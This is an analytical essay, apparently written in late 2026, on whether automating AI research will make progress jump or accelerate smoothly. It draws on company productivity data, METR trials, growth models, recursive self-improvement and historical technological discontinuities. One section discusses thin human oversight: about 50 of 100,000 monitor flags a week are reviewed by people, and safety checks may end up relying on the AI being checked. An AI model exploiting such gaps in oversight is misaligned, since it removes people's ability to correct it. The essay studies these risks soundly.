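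This compares two periods without a control group, so other changes at a fast-growing company could have contributed. But the sudden rise after four flat years makes AI the obvious main cause, and Anthropic says it doesn't reward anyone for writing more lines. Code quality may not have suffered much. Many employees, though not all, thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

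OpenAI found that in mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. The median researcher by agent use used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

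These figures measure effort. An agent that runs for eight hours may do a week of a person's work or spend that time on a dead end, so 3.1 agent-workdays can't be converted into a number of extra researchers. The number of experiments is a closer measure of research output. In August, the number per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But the company's computing power had also grown a lot by then, and more chips allow more experiments even if nobody works faster.

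OpenAI also found that among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that agents completed successfully, more than half involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. But researchers now need less help from one another. Fewer of them post in one of the main internal technical support channels, and one team stopped holding regular advice sessions because so few people came. As AI takes over the engineering, human decisions could become the last bottleneck.

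### What people report and what trials find

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams to compare their output using its model Claude Mythos Preview with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, for projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower but finds the general claim plausible.

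These estimates deserve caution. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it gave little weight to a staff survey on AI use. It criticised the survey's sample size and the framing and coarseness of its questions, and noted from its own research that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

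A controlled trial doesn't rely on people's impressions. METR recruited experienced open-source programmers, had them list tasks from their own projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), so AI was not speeding up this kind of work at that time.

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) reports data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers with a median of ten years' experience. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial.

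| Group | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

In the late-2025 results, the estimated speed with AI was about 1.2 times the unaided speed for the returning programmers and 1.04 times for the new ones. Both results are consistent with AI having made no difference.

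METR considers the second trial unreliable because it probably missed the people and the tasks that gained most from AI. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another never finished any of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR also had trouble timing people who ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked. It concludes that the true gain was probably larger than the trial measured, and larger still by early 2026, but that the data are weak evidence of how much larger.

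The trials don't contradict the Anthropic poll, because they involved different people doing different work with older tools, and none of the tasks was research on new AI models. But such trials are getting harder to run. One programmer compared going back to working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If nobody is willing to work without AI, researchers will no longer be able to measure the unaided pace. They will still be able to measure how fast people work with AI just before the handover, and the size of a jump depends on that pace rather than the unaided one.

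### How much faster models are improving

The best evidence on the baseline would be the pace of AI progress. Anthropic tracks it with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Its safety policy also requires the company to determine whether AI has "dramatically" accelerated its research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that, to meet this test, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than something else, such as more chips.

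Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, concludes that AI had not yet caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In the earlier poll about Mythos Preview, staff put their own productivity gain at around four times, but Anthropic estimated that overall progress had sped up less than twofold. In a comment included in the card, METR suspected that the staff's estimate was too high. Anthropic also admits that its indicators lag, so it would have trouble detecting a very recent acceleration.

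METR then carried out its own investigation, in which its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the source of the estimate mentioned earlier that Anthropic's models gained about two years' worth of progress in one. More exactly, their scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

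*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR estimates that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, but only for the current pace, since it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. The acceleration falls to 1.4 times when models from all developers are included. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

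The finding covers tasks with clear goals and answers, where AI is strongest. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning behind it. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep information from other developers. Even people who saw that evidence could interpret much of it in several plausible ways.

METR and Anthropic also read the index differently. In the September system card, Anthropic suggests that Mythos Preview was a one-time leap and that later models have improved at the old rate from that higher level. METR finds a faster rate of growth since October 2025. In terms of the made-up series in the opening table, Anthropic describes a jump in level and METR a jump in growth rate. On either reading, the jump happened while people were still in the research loop. It is still hard to tell from the later models which reading is right.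 Mythos 5.1 scores 162.0 on Anthropic's index and its predecessor Mythos 5 scores 159.5, but the confidence interval for Mythos 5.1 alone is almost 11 points wide.

In the autumn, people disputed whether progress had reached twice its old pace. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at "not yet" a factor of two, while the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two and added that the overall acceleration might well exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in a November securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold,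 and Cotra thinks it already has. The dispute continued after Anthropic released a newer system card, for Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accuses Anthropic of gaslighting its readers about the risk from automated research.

The two sides give similar numbers. An estimate of 1.9 with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 can't show whether the true figure is slightly below or above two. For the baseline, it matters much more that the figure is closer to two than to four or eight.

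### Why more code is not proportionally more progress

The evidence so far gives very different figures for how much AI has changed research.

| What changed | Size of the change | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer (Anthropic) | 8 times | Second quarter of 2026 against 2024 |
| Output per researcher, self-reported (Anthropic) | About 4 times | With and without AI, March 2026 |
| Improvement of models (METR) | 1.9 times | Since October 2025 against the 19 months before |

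Part of the difference is that lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. Anthropic says its eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An agent may take 300 lines to build the same feature that a good programmer would build in 50.

AI also makes it worthwhile to do things that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Without AI, Anthropic would probably have left most of those errors alone, so the fixes don't amount to four years of extra progress. People tend to do the most valuable work first, so extra work is usually worth less than the work they were already doing.

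Most importantly, code is only one input to AI research. OpenAI points out that researchers also have to think of improvements, design tests, catch bugs during training and combine the successful ideas in one large run, and that a failure at any step can delay everything else. It therefore expects overall progress to lag behind its counts of code and experiments.

Under the earlier formula for labour and computing power, a large increase in one input alone produces a much smaller increase in research output. If the elasticity of substitution is 1, output is L^a × K^(1−a), where L is labour, K is computing power and a is labour's share of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a = 1/3 and no extra computing power, a fourfold increase in labour multiplies research output by about 1.6, and an eightfold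 increase doubles it. METR likewise argues in a note that, given the eightfold increase in code, a gain of more than twofold for Anthropic's researchers is plausible. So employees may be right that they get four times as much done, even though the company's models improve only about twice as fast.

The same caution applies to the claim that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code. The 80% covers only code, and researchers spend much of their time on other things. If AI instead did 80% of all research, and did it almost instantly, research would be about five times as fast as without AI.

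### How much of the gain has already come

METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how much AI has sped up progress at Anthropic so far. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. Researchers already had some help from AI during that period, so the gain over research without AI is probably a little larger.

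The speedup so far is tiny compared with a thousandfold gain. It is less than one of the ten doublings that such a gain requires, and if AI took over all the research tomorrow at 1,000 times the old pace, research would still speed up nearly 600-fold. But few people who have modelled the bottlenecks expect such a pace. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate was that full automation would bring progress to eight times its recent speed. Compared with that estimate, the speedup so far matters a good deal. A handover now would make research 4.7 times as fast as it already is, instead of eight. After a year at the new pace, AI would be just under four years ahead of its trend instead of seven.

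The remaining gain will shrink further if AI assistance keeps improving before the handover. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. If AI-assisted research reached four times the old pace by then, and the total speedup were eightfold, the handover would add only a factor of two. If the pace stayed near twice the old one until a model could do everything, the handover would add a factor of four. We can't yet tell which path we are on, because the acceleration is only about a year old. The evidence does show that the baseline has begun to rise while people still make the important decisions, as Christiano expected. But most of the gain that a fast takeoff would need hasn't come yet, so the late-help case remains possible.

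### What the companies could publish

Better data would narrow the possibilities. In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham welcome the figures that companies released in the first half of 2026 but ask for many more. Their paper with seven other economists gives a detailed list. The most important item is how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies, and measuring that would require knowing how much computing power went into each model since 2024. The list also includes how research spending is split among staff, data, experiments and the AI that helps with research, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

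Companies often publish growth rates without the levels needed to interpret them. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That could be a rise from 0.01% to 1%, which would hardly matter, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would mean that agents were displacing experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues would also like companies to give randomly chosen teams extra staff or computing power and compare the results. Because that is expensive, they suggest instead asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers would make little difference, human labor isn't what limits research, and taking humans out of the loop wouldn't cause much of a jump either.

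The economists designed their list to measure how strongly AI progress speeds up further AI progress. Predicting a jump at the handover also requires knowing what share of a project's duration is spent waiting for people. OpenAI already counts how often researchers intervene in an agent's work. If it also recorded how long each agent waited for a researcher to respond, it could estimate that share directly and track it monthly.

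## After the handover: acceleration without a jump

Suppose AI takes over the last research tasks that humans were doing, and research continues at the same pace the next day. The AI researchers are now improving the software they run on. If they make it twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many of them on the same chips, and they may find the next improvement sooner. Research could become extremely fast within a few years without a sudden jump in any one month.

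Progress could also slow down. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than the work gets harder.

### A growth model for automated research

Economists model this with a formula based on one that Charles Jones published in 1995. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out how the company plans to prevent severe harm from AGI, applies it to AI software:

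growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of the software, I is the research input and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder as the software improves, and λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the gain is smaller because they partly duplicate one another's work.

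Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, K. The research input is then the amount of AI labour the chips can run, which is proportional to the software's efficiency, so I = K × A. Putting this into the formula gives

growth rate of A = θ × K^λ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so growth is faster than exponential; if λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The dividing line is therefore r = 1.

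The arithmetic is easiest if λ is 1. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. If r is 2, the next doubling takes 1.41 times as much work and 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.83, it takes 2.3 times as much work and 1.15 times as long. In the table, the first doubling after the handover always takes six months, the same as the last one before it.

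| Returns to research (r) | 1st doubling (months) | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 10th | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 6 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 10.6 | 21.5 | 123 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 38 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 20 |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. With r at 2, they take 20 months instead of the five years they would take at a steady pace, and the tenth takes only eight days. But each doubling is less than two months shorter than the one before it. With r at 0.83, research slows down after the handover, even though humans are no longer holding it back.

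A jump at the handover would be separate from this acceleration. If removing people made research eight times as fast, every time in the table would shrink to an eighth, but each row would keep its pattern. With r at 2, lowering λ to 0.5 makes the acceleration gentler, because each doubling then takes 0.84 times as long as the last instead of 0.71 times.

### Estimates of the returns to research

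The best-known estimates of r come from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, who studied the history of several kinds of software in 2024. According to the DeepMind paper, their best data were for computer chess, where they estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. This gives a 95% range of roughly 0.54 to 1.12, which includes values above 1. Their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, but the data were too limited to rule out lower values.

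Cunningham and colleagues more recently estimated r for AI models themselves. When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They used an estimate that efficiency triples every year, and found that the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments also roughly tripled each year. So r is about 1, which is the dividing line.

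Their paper also lists other estimates of how fast efficiency grows, and these imply very different values of r. If research effort triples each year, efficiency growth of 2.5-fold a year implies an r of 0.83, 3.5-fold implies 1.14 and tenfold implies 2.1. Across this range, the time needed for the same thousandfold gain in the table above falls from ten years to less than two. The estimates differ partly because some cover only the first stage of training and others cover the whole process. Research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold a year since companies began to use coding agents heavily, which would lower r.

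The DeepMind paper points out two large simplifications in the model. It counts only thinking as research input and leaves out experiments, which makes growth look too fast. It also holds the stock of chips fixed, which makes growth look too slow. Leaving out experiments can change the result a great deal. In the earlier formula for labour and computing power, with both equally important and an elasticity of 1, doubling the AI workforce without adding computing power raises research input by only 41%. r then has to exceed 2 for research to speed itself up. More efficient software may also reduce the computing power that experiments need, but that helps less if researchers have to test their ideas on ever larger models.

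### How strong the feedback is now

The growth model assumes that software twice as efficient brings twice the research input. Cunningham and colleagues break this step into measurable links. More efficient software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort improves the software. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in the other. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop. If the product is above 1, the loop produces what the paper calls self-sustaining acceleration.

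They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling a model's efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, the loop reaches a strength of 1 if each point makes research 15% more productive, because 4.5 points would then roughly double research productivity.

The observed gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI was hardly speeding up the company's engineers. If staff have since become four times as productive, as they reported in the survey described earlier, the gain is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling the software's efficiency would make research only about 50% more productive. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the feedback may be weaker still.

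But their conclusion depends heavily on r. If efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15% to roughly 7%. The same 9% would then mean the acceleration was already sustaining itself. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the most recent points are probably worth more than the first. In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

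Even if a loop's strength starts above 1, it may not stay there. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 1,000 times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed almost in half, and after that further improvements hardly matter. Progress speeds up for a while and then stalls, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Some processes also have little room to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

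Better algorithms could also be of little use without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many past improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. Automated researchers might therefore design far better algorithms whose full benefit would come only once the company could train much larger models. Chip production would then limit how fast capability rises. AI may also get better at designing algorithms, where it can check its results quickly, without improving as much at work that is harder to check.

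Money is a second source of feedback. Better AI earns more, and a company can spend the revenue on chips and data, which improve its AI further. Cunningham and colleagues draw here on Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), who worked out when technologies that improve one another accelerate as a group. No single loop has to be strong enough to cause acceleration alone. If the software loop has a strength of 0.6 and the loops through revenue add 0.5, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates, even though software research has diminishing returns. The loops through revenue are slower because companies have to build data centres and power supplies. They can also run while people are still doing much of the research.

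### Whether the threshold falls at the handover

In the growth model, research starts to speed itself up at the handover only because the model has no stage in which AI does part of the work. Suppose instead that AI does a share f of research, and that human and AI work can partly replace each other, again with an elasticity of 1. Research input is then proportional to A^f, and growth is faster than exponential if r × f exceeds 1. If r is 1.25, this happens once AI does more than 80% of the work, but if r is 0.83, it doesn't happen even with full automation. The threshold coincides with the handover only if r is almost exactly 1.

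People matter more if every project has to wait for them. In the 1,000-day project from earlier, AI did 99% of the work but took up only 9% of the remaining time. Making the AI 1% faster would have shortened the project by only 0.09%, so nearly all the feedback was lost. Removing people made research 11 times as fast and would also make the feedback about 11 times as strong. In this case, the handover does stand out, both for the pace of research and for how that pace changes afterward.

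Data from Anthropic gives some idea of which case is closer to the truth. Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, according to company figures cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. If waiting for people took up the same share of a whole project's time, removing them would make research at most five times as fast and the feedback about five times as strong. The true share is probably lower, because one engineer often runs several agents at once, and an idle agent doesn't delay a project if the engineer is busy with another part of it.

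Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* reaches a similar result with a different model. Burtsev borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics, where it is the number of people each patient infects. For AI research he defines it as

R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and makes it into the next system, and σ is how quickly research gets harder. R works much like Yudkowsky's k, in that improvements build on one another when R is above 1 and fade out when it is below 1.

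The formula has no term for human-level AI or for the absence of people. A company whose staff test and adopt AI's ideas efficiently can have a high χ, while a fully autonomous system can have a low one because most of its ideas fail. In one of Burtsev's simulations, R rises slightly above 1 and falls back below it well before AI reaches human level. In another, three laboratories each have an R below 1, but the group's R is above 1 because they learn so much from one another. The handover therefore matters only to the extent that it raises χ or shortens the cycle.

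*Examining intuitions around discontinuity driven by recursive self improvement (RSI)*, a short online essay, argues against the older idea that progress will leap once an AI can edit itself directly. An AI with access to its own workings wouldn't automatically know which of the countless possible changes would make it smarter, just as a person who could rewire their own brain wouldn't know where to start. On this view, self-editing would bring ordinary, incremental gains. This weakens the case for a jump from self-editing, but it doesn't address large numbers of automated researchers, who would find improvements by experiment.

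### How long each cycle takes

Taken literally, the growth model allows infinite progress in a finite time. With r at 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 20.5 months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and examines what would prevent it.

Ord's answer depends on the generation time, the time it takes for an improvement to produce AI that can make the next one. In an early example by Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This requires the time for each round of improvement to shrink towards zero. If a round can never take less than, say, a week, only finitely many rounds fit into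 four years, and each adds a finite amount.

Some rounds could take only seconds, such as when an AI rewrites the instructions and tools it works with, but Ord expects gains of this kind to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. A better training method takes months to produce a better model, and a new way of making chips can take decades. Ord therefore thinks AI research would probably go from exponential growth at human speed to exponential growth at machine speed, with a period of rising growth rates in between. Eventually it would level off. The middle period begins while people are still doing much of the research, so removing them would come late in a longer change.

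Burtsev's model has a similar speed limit. If an improvement takes six months to feed back into research and R is 2, its effects can't double more than once every six months, however many chips or researchers the company adds. If R is 1.1, doubling takes at least 3.6 years. Cutting the delay from six months to one would let the effects grow six times as fast in both cases. Removing people would shorten the delay only by the time spent waiting for them.

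Burtsev also simulated how long it might take AI to go from human level to superintelligence, using a six-month delay and different strengths of feedback.

| Strength of feedback (a) | Years until human level | Years from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 53 |
| 3 | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These are not forecasts, because Burtsev set the first row to match expert surveys, chose feedback strengths to cover a wide range, and placed both thresholds at arbitrary points on the scale. But every simulated path is smooth, even when strong feedback shortens the second stage from 72 years to less than six months.

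But a minimum cycle time doesn't guarantee small steps. Suppose a company produces a new system every three months, and the feedback is so strong that a measure of capability squares each time, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The last step is eight doublings, up from four in the step before, so at the previous rate it would have taken six months instead of three. AI Impacts would call that a discontinuity of three months. The new system would still be 256 times as capable as the last one its testers examined.

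Measurements can't easily show which path research is on. Ord says that progress over a limited period can't prove or rule out an explosion, because the feedback could strengthen or weaken later. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after is faster than exponential, but capability would never become infinite if that pattern continued. Ord suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times. He also warns that even if research became ten times as fast and then stopped accelerating, it would bring a decade of progress every year.

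### A jump in time but not in effort

DeepMind's paper allows for such acceleration while assuming what it calls "approximate continuity". It expects AI's general capabilities to improve fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort increase, but doesn't expect them to improve smoothly over time. If AI becomes as good as experts at machine learning research, the paper sees a significant chance of "a large discontinuous jump with respect to time". Research effort would also jump, so capabilities would stay on trend relative to it.

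Most of the paper's direct evidence concerns computing power. In one analysis, researchers predicted the scores of models trained with ten times as much computing power on broad tests to within 20 percentage points. Scores on individual tasks are less predictable, but DeepMind's researchers found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to over 90% correct in one step. This is evidence that progress is smooth as models get larger, but it is weak evidence about what happens when AI does the research, since AI had done hardly any research on its own by early 2025.

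Research effort is also hard to measure once AI supplies it. An hour of work by a better AI counts for more than an hour by a worse one, but it's hard to say how much more. If analysts judge that by how much progress the better AI makes, progress will always seem proportional to effort, and no evidence could disprove the claim that it is. To test the claim, they would need a separate measure of effort, such as the computing power the AIs use or how well they do on a fixed set of research problems.

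If the claim is right, developers can still learn from each system before they build a much stronger one. But this takes time, and according to the paper there might be "very little calendar time to react". In episode 45 of the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan told Samuel Albanie, one of the paper's authors, that he would have expected this kind of learning to be hard if everything happened very quickly.

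Faster research would make it harder for investigators and legislators to keep up, even if progress stayed on trend relative to research effort. METR's investigation at Anthropic took 11 weeks. If research were eight times as fast, as in Davidson and Houlden's central estimate for full automation, the company would make about 20 months' worth of progress at the old pace during an investigation of that length. If a law took two years to pass, 16 years' worth of progress would happen in the meantime.

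DeepMind answers that AI will also do most of the work on safety. If safety research speeds up as much as other research, a jump that looks large in calendar time will look much smaller relative to the thought that has gone into preparing for it. This could work for research, but it works less well for decisions that people want to keep for themselves. Suppose AI is 100 times as fast as people and does all the research on capabilities, but people keep 5% of the safety work because they don't trust AI to judge it. By the earlier formula, safety work becomes about 17 times as fast, compared with 100 times for capability research. Handing over the last 5% would close the gap, but people would then be relying on the AI that the safety work is supposed to check.

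Human checking is already a small part of the process. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and that people review about 50 of them. According to the same report, the companies expect a complete handover in 2027 to 2028, which leaves perhaps two years at today's pace to get slower institutions ready.

Smooth progress relative to effort has one advantage, which is that a company can control the pace of progress by controlling its own effort. It could let its AI researchers do a fixed amount of work, stop them, test the result and continue only when the tests were finished. Progress that would otherwise have come in a sudden leap would then come in steps, and each step could take as long as people needed. But the company would have to be willing to leave most of its AI researchers idle while its competitors'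 kept working, unless a rule applied to all of them.

### Where AI researchers disagree

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profit organisations. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to progress from coding assistant to independent researcher, but they disagreed about what would happen next.

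Two researchers in the study disagreed on a point close to the question of a jump. A scientist at a leading company believed in a "bootstrapping level", at which a model can judge and rank its own answers and human time will "drop out" as a limit on progress. Another researcher objected to treating self-improvement as something that "one day somebody will try" and get working. In this researcher's view, AI was already adding gradually to the supply of research labour. Both could be right about the technology, since a model's judgement can improve gradually and still remove a bottleneck once it is good enough.

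The interviewees also disagreed about how hard it would be to automate research. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen people distinguished between running experiments and having good ideas, and often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought AI would easily produce ideas but struggle to tell good ones from bad. Interviewees raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews, though only two people clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement altogether.

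Each side explained the other's views. People at the companies said they had watched sceptical predictions fail year after year. Academics pointed out that companies have to impress investors, and one said that colleagues who raise the subject risk looking like crackpots. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to take a job at a leading AI company. These explanations may account for some of the difference, but they don't show who is right.

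The study can't show how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and sought out dissenters. A much larger survey of AI researchers, cited in the DeepMind paper, found a median probability of 20% for explosive growth within two years of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The interviews also predate most of the evidence from 2026. One participant named 40-hour tasks as a milestone to watch for. According to Cunningham and colleagues, models now generally beat people given eight to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but still do badly at complex debugging.

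Whether progress jumps or merely accelerates affects what governments can do about it, and the researchers were also divided over how to respond. Half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models that can do AI research to themselves, which would hide an acceleration from outsiders. Some wanted red lines, limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments. Others thought any limit precise enough to enforce would miss the real danger, and several of them preferred to make companies report how much of their research AI was doing. A former researcher at a leading company considered red lines the crudest form of supervision but the most trustworthy.

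## What happened when machines replaced people in other work

If removing the last people from a process makes it improve suddenly, fields where machines have already replaced people should show sudden improvements too. Chess, Go and some older technologies have records good enough to check for them.

### How often technologies jump

The largest search for sudden advances in technology is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). AI Impacts looked for famous breakthroughs, offered a bounty for suggestions, and picked a measure for each case, such as the height of the tallest structure. It studied 38 trends in 21 areas and found that 20 had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had at least one equal to 100 or more years.

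Many of these trends were too short or noisy for a departure from them to mean much. AI Impacts calls a jump "robust" if it is clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Only ten events produced robust jumps of more than 100 years, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes all of them.

| Event | Year | Measure | Size of the jump (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
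| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 |
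| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Some of these jumps happened because someone wanted an extreme result and accepted the drawbacks. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city, but the German army wanted to frighten Parisians. Grace suspects engineers could have built such a gun earlier.

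In the trends AI Impacts (2019) studied, large robust jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, or roughly 1% per decade. The true rate for technology in general is probably lower, because AI Impacts says it deliberately looked for cases that seemed discontinuous. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found a "big" jump in 12 of 50 technologies. It supposes that a third of those might meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would be 8% of technologies, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' trends.

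AI Impacts' essay on AGI therefore starts from a low base rate for large jumps. It reviews the arguments that AI is special, finds none of them convincing, and concludes that a large jump is unlikely, though it considers the question open. The essay relied on only about five verified jumps. After the longer search, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, but still not very common.

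A yearly rate may also be the wrong measure for a takeoff, which could pack decades of progress into a few years. Large robust jumps made up about 14% of all the progress in an average trend. If a takeoff is like a long stretch of ordinary technological history sped up, the chance of a jump somewhere in it is well above 1%.

Whether a jump appears also depends on what is measured. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 jumps per measure for 16 features of products, such as the size of ships, and 0.7 for the other 22 measures, counting only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in energy per weight, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in the cost of a given amount of explosive power.

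DeepMind's paper on AGI safety suggests that measures many people are trying to improve rarely jump because progress on them is the sum of many contributions. Suppose a year's progress normally comes from 100 equal improvements. If one is ten times as large as usual, the year brings only 9% more progress. If progress normally comes from just two, the same surprise makes the year's progress 5.5 times as large. Grace leaves open whether heavily optimised measures do jump less, since AI Impacts didn't test this directly.

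This explanation fits lucky discoveries better than the handover. Separate surprises average out, but replacing all the researchers at once could speed up all 100 improvements together. The base rate is therefore a good reason to doubt that a single clever idea will make AI progress jump, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of changing who does the research.

### Teams in chess

People kept helping chess programs for years after the programs surpassed them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the next year Kasparov played a match in which both sides could consult a computer. From 2005 to 2008, eight "freestyle" tournaments allowed any combination of people and chess engines. The tournament director Nickel (2014) recalls in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that teams of people and engines, known as centaurs, did better overall than engines alone, though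 the engines had some spectacular successes.

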